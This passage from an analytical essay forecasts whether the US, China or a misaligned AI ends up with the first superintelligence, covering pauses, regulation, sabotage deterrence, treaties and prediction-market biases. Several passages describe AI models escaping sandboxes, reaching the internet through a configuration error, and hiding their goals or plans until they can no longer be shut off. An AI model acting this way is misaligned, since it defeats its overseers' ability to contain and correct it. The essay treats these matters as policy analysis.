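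### What could stop a leader from getting away

While algorithms leak, a rival gets many of the leader's discoveries without having to make them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A spy also keeps sending secrets to Beijing until August 2027. A rival still needs compute to use what it gets, though, and secrecy increases as the stakes rise. After the Americans catch the last spy, DeepCent's lag grows from two months to three by November.

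Automated research also has to wait for experiments. When OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as before. That speedup is tiny for a workforce of that size because OpenBrain is short of compute for experiments.

Factories take even longer to set up. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain estimates that converting 10% of American car factories would produce perhaps 100,000 robots a month. A superintelligence can design a robot quickly, but someone still has to buy the equipment, assemble it and move it to the right place. If an ASI needed a large robot army to disarm China, it would probably take many months, and possibly years.

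Hacking could be a way around this, since it needs no factories. But in *AI 2027*, the United States and China are deadlocked in cyberwarfare while their AIs are about equally good. The United States gains the advantage as its AI pulls ahead, but its attacks only slow China down. A leader with a much larger lead in ability might do better, and whether anyone gets that far ahead depends partly on takeoff speed.

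Nuclear weapons are probably the most serious obstacle to a leader that relies on open force. Safer-3, the predecessor of Safer-4, warns the American government that China might start a war, possibly a nuclear war, if it saw it was about to lose. As long as a rival government can destroy its attacker's cities, the first ASI has to build reliable missile defences or find a way to stop the rival without provoking a launch. Deterrence works less well against covert methods. The Chinese government in the slowdown ending still has its missiles, but they don't protect it from a coup in which its own AI takes part.

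Mateusz thinks a race in which nobody gains a decisive advantage could end up like the Cold War, with displays of power and proxy wars but neither side daring to strike first. He also points to the Sentinelese, a very small community with only stone-age technology on an island in the Bay of Bengal. They have violently resisted every attempt at contact, and the much more powerful outside world has never managed to impose its way of life on them.

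The example is better evidence about intentions than about power. A modern navy could conquer the island, but nobody is willing to do something so immoral. An ASI under a democratic government's control might face similar limits, and its operators might spend months arguing about whether to use it. A misaligned ASI wouldn't share those scruples, although it might have to hide its plans until its builders could no longer switch it off. In AI 2027, Agent-5 spends months gaining people's trust because an open coup would be too risky. Different things would slow a misaligned ASI down, so it isn't clear that it would stop its rivals faster than a government-controlled one would.

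### If progress levels off

A leader also loses some of its advantage if it reaches a limit to progress before its rivals do. *AI 2027* gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times as fast. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another 5 to 10 years, the AIs reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind reaches the same limits about two months later if it can work at the same speed. Its AI would then be almost as good as the leader's, unless the leader had used the two months to do something irreversible.

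In one scenario in Peter McCluskey's *Beating China to ASI* (2025), several projects produce superintelligences that are about equally capable, so being first brings no lasting advantage. This could happen because returns diminish just as the projects approach superintelligence, or because each company's AI persuades it that going further would be too dangerous until people understand alignment better.

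McCluskey presents this as one of several possibilities and doesn't rank it as the most likely. He says he has no real prediction about whether the first country to build ASI would seize control of the world. He also assumes that AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, or a bit more, which is much less than the dominance doctrine implies. More broadly, he claims that the choice of country matters less than people think. He expects the possible leaders within each country to differ much more than the two countries do.

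A plateau in AI capabilities is less likely to lead to several competing ASIs if it comes far above human ability, because one AI might defeat its rivals before reaching it. A plateau close to the human level would make competing systems more likely, but some of them might not be capable enough to count as ASIs.

### What forecasters expect

A small market on Manifold covers almost exactly the coexistence condition. *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* resolves YES if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. Its price was 64% in December 2025, with 18 traders. Both figures had been the same in April, so there had probably been almost no trading in between.

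The price reflects a few people's opinions, backed by play money, in a market that may stay open until 2300. The remaining 36% covers every other outcome, mostly a second ASI that arrives in time. An ASI could also meet the test for YES without being able to stop every rival. It might be more powerful than the American government in most respects and still be unable to shut down a project that a nuclear power was determined to protect.

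Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) seems to point the other way. It asks whether transformative AI will lead to a singleton, meaning a single power that controls everything, or a multipolar world. In November 2025, 59 forecasters gave a singleton a 33% chance. In October 2024, the forecast was 50% with 54 forecasters, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 17% to 74%. The forecast fell 17 points with only five more forecasters, which suggests either that earlier forecasters changed their minds or that the community forecast is easy to move.

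The two numbers can both be right because the questions differ. If the events of *AI 2027* happened, two ASIs would probably exist before either was stronger than every government, so the Manifold market would resolve NO. But both endings lead to Consensus-1, which could well count as a singleton on Metaculus. Alternatively, the first ASI could be stronger than any one government but never control the world, which would mean YES on Manifold and no singleton on Metaculus. For both forecasts to be correct, this second outcome would need a probability of at least 31% (64% minus 33%). That seems high, so the two groups probably disagree to some extent.

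Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) gives an even lower figure. In December 2024, 54 forecasters gave a 7% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. This is weak evidence for competing ASIs, since a government might take over the only ASI, or nobody might have built one by then. It does suggest that these forecasters don't expect the leading company to leave all its competitors behind quickly.

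If Manifold's remaining 36% and Metaculus's 67% for a multipolar world are both treated as rough estimates of the chance of competing ASIs, the range is about one third to two thirds. The evidence on takeoff speed doesn't justify a much narrower range. Forecasters who expect takeoff to last a few months have good reason to estimate near the bottom of the range or below it, while those who expect it to last several years, or who count two American companies as rivals, have good reason to estimate near the top.

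## How pauses, regulation, sabotage and agreements change the odds

The leading project can give up some of its lead to work on safety. If an American company is four months ahead of its Chinese rival, about the gap recent estimates suggest, a two-month pause that China doesn't join would halve that lead.

A pause could shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law from the AI Futures Project, points out that slower American progress would also slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If the Chinese rival moved at 60% of its usual speed without new American models to learn from, a two-month pause would shorten the lead by only 1.2 months.

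Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how the company uses the time. In the invented example below, pausing lowers an American project's chance of coming first from 80% to 75%. An American builder has a 30% chance of losing control of its ASI, or 20% if it uses the pause well. Builders elsewhere have a 38% chance of losing control. All the figures assume that somebody builds an ASI.

| Outcome | No pause | Pause used well | Pause wasted |
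|---|---|---|---|
| American-led | 56% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Led by China or another country | 12.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Misaligned | 31.6% | 24.5% | 32% |

A pause that works lowers the chance of a misaligned superintelligence, which makes both American-led and foreign-led outcomes more likely. A wasted pause helps only America's rivals and slightly raises the risk of misalignment. To keep the American-led share at 56%, the pause has to raise an American builder's chance of keeping control from 70% to about 75%. Someone who fears a Chinese victory as much as a misaligned ASI would still accept the tradeoff in the middle column, but someone who fears it three times as much would not.

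### Why safety rules cost days and pauses cost months

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules hardly affect America's lead. He starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he considers a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of bills like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mostly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

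He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes the same work would cost OpenAI $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce an American training run from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times.

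Under the earlier conversion from compute to months, a 2% rise in costs shortens America's lead by about three days, whether that lead is four months or twelve. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth two years, as in Alexander's upper estimate, the loss is about six days.

Alexander also considers the possibility that he is badly wrong and there will be ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Doubling the cost would lose America about 3.6 months, or most of its current lead, and he accepts that this could change who wins a close race. His conclusion therefore holds only if the rules add little to the cost of training.

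Alexander also leaves out pauses, including one-sided ones, because most people who want a pause want a treaty that binds China too. A company that stops on its own for two months loses two months even if stopping costs it no money. That is about 20 times the time it would lose from a 2% rise in training costs.

He thinks export controls matter far more than safety rules. He cites Institute for Progress projections that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also approved chip sales it was then considering. If the leading projects' compute differed by the same ratios, smuggling would shorten America's lead by about six months and the sales would shorten it by another eight. A government that wanted more time for safety could therefore gain some by enforcing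 its chip rules.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models' weights, which should make theft harder, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused its frontier training twice this year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

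OpenAI used part of the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy route out that the agents could have hidden from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and moved frontier training into offline environments, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

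Anthropic's latest delay is longer and didn't follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* puts the delay at six weeks or more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

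At the start of December, OpenAI is training again and Anthropic is waiting. Eleven days is about 9% of a four-month lead, and six weeks is about a third. But these pauses probably shortened the American lead by much less, because other American companies kept working. If Anthropic falls behind OpenAI or Google, the country's lead over China hardly changes. That lead shrinks by the full length of a pause only if every American company near the front stops.

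A company therefore risks losing to its American competitors long before it risks losing to China, and its lead over those competitors may be much shorter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" aren't enough and that the whole frontier of AI development needs a predictable pace that outsiders can verify.

### Slowing everyone down by law

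Amodei wants the same thing, although he rejects a complete stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues for slowing down because AI has become much better at building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

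A year or two is three to six times as long as a four-month lead, so America would fall behind if it took that much time, unless China slowed down too or the lead first became much longer. Amodei wants to do both. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits across democratic countries, and finally coordinating with China, while the United States keeps its export controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

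In the second essay he also proposes a legal speed limit, which La Nación describes as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could work on its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it won't use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training ends.

Alexander's 1–2% figure doesn't apply to rules like these, because they cause delays. The faster the takeoff, the more progress a delay holds back. If AI contributes little to research, a wait holds back very little. If AI makes research 25 times as fast, as in one stage of *AI 2027*, a 14-day wait can hold back almost a year's worth of ordinary progress, and a 90-day wait more than six years' worth. The rule is meant to slow progress this way, but it would also help a rival that didn't have to wait.

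The AI Futures Project, which likes this feature, suggests a stricter version in which companies could use an AI for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. Its other proposals limit compute. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making their models more capable. A regulator could hardly tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would make companies publish their safety research. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then give its discoveries to its competitors.

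The group eventually wants outside assessors to estimate the risk each company creates, and the government to set a limit. In its example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group gives these numbers only as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment. If the numbers were right, limiting the pace of development would affect the final odds more than almost any plausible change in who builds superintelligence first.

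Some people who support the policy don't trust the companies to carry it out. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence can get. Those limits would presumably last only if they bound every country.

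In September, Beijing rejected the American calls to slow down. Amodei proposes that China accept limits while America continues to deny it chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably read that as a request to stay in second place.

### Sabotage

A country that can't persuade its rival to slow down could try to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will do this, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. They argue that a rival that alone had superintelligence would threaten a great power's survival. They expect cyberattacks on data centres and perhaps physical attacks on chips and power supplies. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, because neither side should try to race ahead if it knows that the other will sabotage the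 attempt.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He uses America as the leader and China as the saboteur, but the argument also applies to other pairs of rivals. Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
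|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets ASI | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | No American promise made before ASI would bind America afterwards | China fears a war, or thinks it can catch up |
| America backs down | 60% | American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China | Hawks could win the argument, or AI work could move underground |

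Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that this process slows AI by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his own figures the chance of that delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that America also backs down. In the remaining 17% or so, China carries out serious sabotage and America doesn't back down, and some of those futures would end in a major war.

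America's current lead is less than six months, so sabotage that delayed its projects by six months could put China in front if China kept working and America didn't retaliate. Delaney thinks this is unlikely because America would probably escalate if China attacked its projects while advancing its own, and a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on Chinese AI. Successful sabotage would therefore mostly delay ASI everywhere and keep the two countries close in the AI race, which makes competing ASIs more likely.

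Knowing when to attack is difficult. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves gradually, and America could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without crossing an obvious line. Spies might tell China exactly what an American laboratory has built, but not what the system will be able to do in six months. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, so they might dismiss a correct warning.

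False alarms are the opposite danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an American project is within months of ASI, and Chinese intelligence would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the project were that close and 15% of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then be right only 37% of the time (8 ÷ 21.5), so a government that attacked at the first alarm would usually be attacking a project that wasn't close. These rates are invented, but even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare.

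Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, so it is presumably more careful. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show America where the limit was and leave time to negotiate. That seems plausible if takeoff lasts a year or more, but there may be no time for small steps if it lasts a few months.

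Better security makes deterrence harder. Delaney suggests that people who want deterrence to work should keep American laboratories' security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. But that would also make the model weights easier to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead tightening security with offline training and isolated computing clusters, which protects their lead but makes it harder for China to tell how close they are to superintelligence.

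Katzke and Futerman argue more broadly that the assumptions that make a race look worth winning also make it dangerous. If ASI would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before it is finished, which adds to the risk of losing control during such fast progress. If ASI wouldn't be decisive, coming second is bearable and there is much less reason to hurry. This is a convincing argument against starting a race that wouldn't otherwise happen, but it is less useful to a government that thinks its rival will race regardless, because holding back then removes only part of the danger.

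### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement could slow both countries without sabotage. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could prevent an accidental war, for instance if one country's AI agents escaped and attacked the other's networks.

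Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with US-China competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Neither the channel nor the promise limits what anyone may train, so they hardly affect who builds ASI first or whether the builder keeps control.

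Both governments talk about safety but want different things. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American chip rules of 16 November. At the same summit, Trump said AI needs careful management but that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

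A binding limit on training therefore looks unlikely any time soon, although a frightening accident could change both leaders' minds quickly. American politics may change too. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington.

Any limit would also need inspections that both sides trust. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement. The longer a pause lasts, the more a secret project can gain. If a Chinese project secretly continued at a third of its normal speed, it would gain four months during a one-year pause, which is America's whole lead, but only about three weeks during a two-month pause. Inspections that might miss a small project might therefore be good enough for a short pause but not for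 a long one.

Even a pause that both countries honoured could help China, because it would have more time to build its own chip industry. In the earlier example with three periods, forecaster A put China's chance of coming first at 19%. If a mutual pause halved A's estimate of the chance of an early ASI to 20%, and left 40% each for the middle and late periods, China's chance would rise to 25%. An agreement that also limited chip production could prevent this, but China would give up its best route to first place and would probably want access to American chips in return.

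## Combining the parts into one set of probabilities

If somebody builds an ASI, the chance of each country-led outcome is the chance that the country's project is first times the chance that it keeps control of the ASI. The remaining probability is the chance of a misaligned ASI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the United States has a 78% chance of being first, China has 19% and all other countries together have 3%. China's 19% is the total from the earlier example for the forecaster who expected ASI fairly soon. Whichever project is first has a 30% chance of losing control of its ASI.

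P(American-led) = 0.78 × 0.70 = 54.6%

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of losing control. The range from 20% to 70% matches the published estimates that come closest to measuring that probability.

| Outcome | 20% lose control | 30% | 44% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led | 62.4% | 54.6% | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Chinese-led | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Other-country | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
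| Misaligned | 20% | 30% | 44% | 70% |

Misaligned superintelligence overtakes American-led superintelligence as the most likely outcome when the chance of losing control rises above about 44%. The exact threshold is *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), or 0.78 ÷ 1.78, where *p* is the chance that America is first. This threshold can never exceed 50%, so anyone who thinks the builder will probably lose control has to rate misaligned as the most likely outcome, however far ahead they think America is. An other-country ASI is the least likely outcome throughout the table, and would overtake the misaligned outcome only if the chance of losing control fell below about 3%.

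The American-led share depends more on whether developers keep control than on who is first. In the earlier example, a slower takeoff lowers America's chance of being first from 78% to 67%. If the chance of losing control is 30%, that reduces the American-led share by about eight points. Raising the chance of losing control from 20% to 70% reduces the share by 39 points. American projects also account for most of the misaligned share, with 23.4 of the 30 points in the 30% column.

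### Several superintelligences, or none

Competing ASIs can occur within any of the four outcomes. If the chance of this is 50% whichever outcome occurs, adding it to the list as a fifth item would bring the total to 150%. To list it separately, a forecaster has to subtract a total of 50 points from the other four.

Adding a deadline means multiplying each outcome's probability by the chance that an ASI arrives in time. If an ASI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without one, the chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The last column rounds this to 40%.

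| Outcome | If somebody builds an ASI | Competing ASIs listed separately | With a five-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-led | 54.6% | 27.3% | 21.8% |
| Chinese-led | 13.3% | 6.65% | 5.3% |
| Other-country | 2.1% | 1.05% | 0.8% |
| Misaligned | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Competing ASIs | (included above) | 50% | (included above) |
| No ASI yet | – | – | 60% |

The American-led share is 54.6% in one column and 21.8% in another, although America's prospects are the same in both. People who quote these numbers without saying which list they used will seem to disagree when they don't.

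The even split of competing ASIs is probably wrong. *Trajectories to 2036*, a forum essay about human-level AI, describes futures in which the United States leads, China catches up, or the two fight. In its "Two Clan World", both countries deploy many roughly equal AIs, which might serve their own governments or collude against both. The essay also suggests that military officials might help a misaligned AI in an enemy country, because sabotaging the enemy would bring immediate benefits, while a planetary catastrophe would seem theoretical. If so, competition makes losing control more likely, and more than half of the misaligned share belongs under competing ASIs. The essay's chart omits probabilities, partly because it doesn't show every branch, so they wouldn't add up to 100%.

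The last column also wrongly uses China's chance of being first at any date. In the earlier example, China had only a 5% chance of being first if ASI arrives in the early period. If that period ends at the deadline, the Chinese-led share should be 40% × 5% × 70%, or 1.4%, about a quarter of the table's 5.3%.

### Mistakes in combining published estimates

Overlapping answers also cause trouble in real markets. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google at 35%, and its thirteen answers added up to 365%. Dividing everything by 3.65 would put Anthropic at 15%, but that makes sense only if exactly one answer can be right. A military laboratory could be responsible together with a company, and "open-source community" overlaps with two other answers. The creator had warned in *AI Doom Markets* that the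 market's probabilities were meaningless while it was empty, and they were not much more informative after only nine people had traded.

Another mistake is to read a forecast about AGI as one about ASI. The two are easy to confuse, even within one question. The background to Manifold's *Will China or the US announce AGI* describes AGI as matching or surpassing people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It then says Americans see the race as one toward self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power, which is closer to ASI.

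Forecasts of different milestones can contradict each other when combined. Taking Metaculus's October 2026 median date for weak AGI and adding its median for the time from there to superintelligence puts superintelligence around the start of 2030. That is ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI system, 8 November 2030. This doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, because medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Someone building a tree should still take the dates from one consistent set of forecasts if they can find one.

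Forecasts also go out of date. In October 2025, the median forecast for the first general AI system was June 2033, according to a panel beside the Metaculus question by Anthony (2020). Over the next year, it moved 31 months earlier. Between June and October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved from June 2028 to September 2027. A 2025 estimate of China's chances may therefore assume that China has until 2033 to build its own chip industry. Combining that estimate with a 2026 forecast of when AI will arrive could overstate China's chances by counting years it may not have.

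The hardest mistake to spot is treating who builds ASI and whether they keep control as independent. A modest difference between countries in the risk of losing control doesn't change the final probabilities much. If American builders lose control 30% of the time and everyone else 38%, as in an earlier example, the Chinese-led share falls from 13.3% to 11.8% and the misaligned share rises to 31.8%.

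Takeoff speed can matter more, because it affects both the race and control. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, with these invented inputs:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States first | 90% | 66% | 78% |
| China first | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| Another country first | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| The builder loses control | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The averages are the same as the original inputs, but the results differ. The American-led share falls from 54.6% to 52.2%. The Chinese-led share rises by about a sixth, from 13.3% to 15.5%, because China tends to win in the futures where control is easier. The misaligned share stays at 30%, so checking only that number wouldn't reveal the error.

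*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* gives a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe on the unipolar branch and a 3/4 chance on the multipolar one, because a unipolar attempt encourages cutting corners on safety and is easier to misuse. Its overall forecast is 17% for a unipolar outcome without catastrophe and 25% for a multipolar one. Assuming independence would reverse that ranking, because applying the average chance of avoiding catastrophe, 5/12, to both branches gives 28% and 14%.

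### Why markets price these outcomes badly

In a market that covered all four outcomes, traders would do the combining, but prices could be distorted because people bet on what they can collect. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a bet on Yes can never pay out on a question about extinction, so traders have a reason to choose No whatever they believe.

This also affects bets on other events, as *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates with a die. A contract that pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6 should cost 50 cents. But if everyone dies on a roll of 1 and nobody has to pay, only the other five rolls matter to a bettor. Three of them win, so the contract is worth 60 cents. In general, the price approaches the chance of the event given that humanity survives until the bet pays out.

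This can greatly distort the prices of the four outcomes. Suppose half of the misaligned futures leave nobody to collect. Those futures have a 15% chance, so each contract's price is the probability of its remaining futures divided by 0.85. The American-led contract would trade at 64 cents instead of 55, and the misaligned one at 18 cents instead of 30. If every misaligned future left nobody to collect, the misaligned contract would be worthless, and the other three would trade at 78, 19 and 3 cents. Prices would then reflect only who is likely to build the first ASI, even if every trader knew the true odds.

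The effect is small in markets that close soon. The same essay considers a bet that China will invade Taiwan by the end of 2025. It assumes a 3% chance of extinction by then, which an invasion would nearly eliminate. Under those assumptions, the bias should raise the price only from 9 cents to 9.27 cents. The bias disappears if the contract pays out before the catastrophe, because the loser is still alive to pay. It matters most for long-running questions, which include most questions about superintelligence.

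*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that this is a smaller problem than people's irrationality about catastrophic risks, which markets do little to correct. It notes that many catastrophes would be survivable or slow, and that the economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to shelters. A ticket would be valuable in a disaster, so its price could reflect how likely people think one is. Tickets might work for a nuclear war or a plague, but a shelter offers less protection from a superintelligence that is searching for the people inside.

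Long waits make prices less reliable in another way. Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen in the next 25 years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 then if the event hasn't happened is worth only about 38 cents to them today, so they wouldn't bet against the event unless the market put its probability above about 62%. Scrooge McDuck writes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that Manifold's extinction markets trade more like opinion polls, because a Yes bet can't pay out and a No bet offers a poor return.

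A market could pay interest on the money it holds, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that a trader might then need to put up only $10 now for a $100 bet that settles in 2050. Another commenter asks what payout could be worth as much as $50 is now in a world where AI has killed everybody. Metaculus has no betting, so forecasters don't tie up any money. It encourages them to give their true beliefs on questions like these, which relies on honesty rather than incentives.

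Someone also has to settle the bets, which nobody could do after extinction. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* tries to avoid this problem by polling experts in 2100 about how worried people should have been in 2023. Traders objected that the market's creator may be dead by then and that hindsight bias would be enormous. Experts who are alive to be polled will probably conclude that the risk was low.

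Control would be even harder to judge, because a misaligned system that hides its goals looks exactly like an aligned one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American government trusts its superintelligence for years, so a market could have paid out on "American-led" long before the system killed almost everyone.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few forecasts from decades ago can be tested. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many are too imprecise to score. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them is secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected.

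Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few direct tests in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scoring predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters in both years estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Those in 1997 also estimated which countries' borders would change and which countries would lose territory to secession. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

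Accuracy fell with time on both nuclear weapons and borders, but errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders. The researchers used Brier scores, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Expertise helped on nuclear weapons, where specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. It didn't help on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

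Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders because these change slowly and have well-known causes, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. Frontier AI changes quickly, and there are no past superintelligences to learn from. The study's scale was also too coarse for small risks, since it went up in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. A panel using it couldn't distinguish a 1% chance of an other-country superintelligence from a 4% chance.

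Shorter-term forecasts about AI have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, of which 38 have been settled. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. But forecasters don't underestimate every technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

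Individual forecasters, including the experts, also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The group's median forecast did much better, but not well enough to show that it beat the second rule. The institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.

The most important result for the tree is that accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risk. Asking the forecasters with the best short-term records therefore can't settle whether the chance of losing control is nearer 20% or 70%. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range answers read more like opinion polls than forecasts. That goes a bit far, since opinions can be well or badly reasoned, but nobody yet knows whose deserve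 more weight.

More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both estimates already look low compared with Metaculus's current forecast dates for AGI.

### Nearer questions that predict later ones

Researchers have tried to find events in the next few years that would help forecasters predict the distant outcome. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives China a 19% chance of building the first ASI, and gives a 10% chance that a Chinese laboratory will lead the world in automated AI research by the end of 2028. If the forecaster would raise China's chance to 55% if that happened, they must lower it to 15% if it didn't, because 0.10 × 55 + 0.90 × 15 = 19.

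On average, the answer would move the forecast by 7.2 points (0.10 × 36 + 0.90 × 4). If the chance of such a Chinese lead were only 1%, the average change would be about 0.7 points. A good question therefore needs an uncertain answer that could move the forecast substantially.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea to look for better questions about human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

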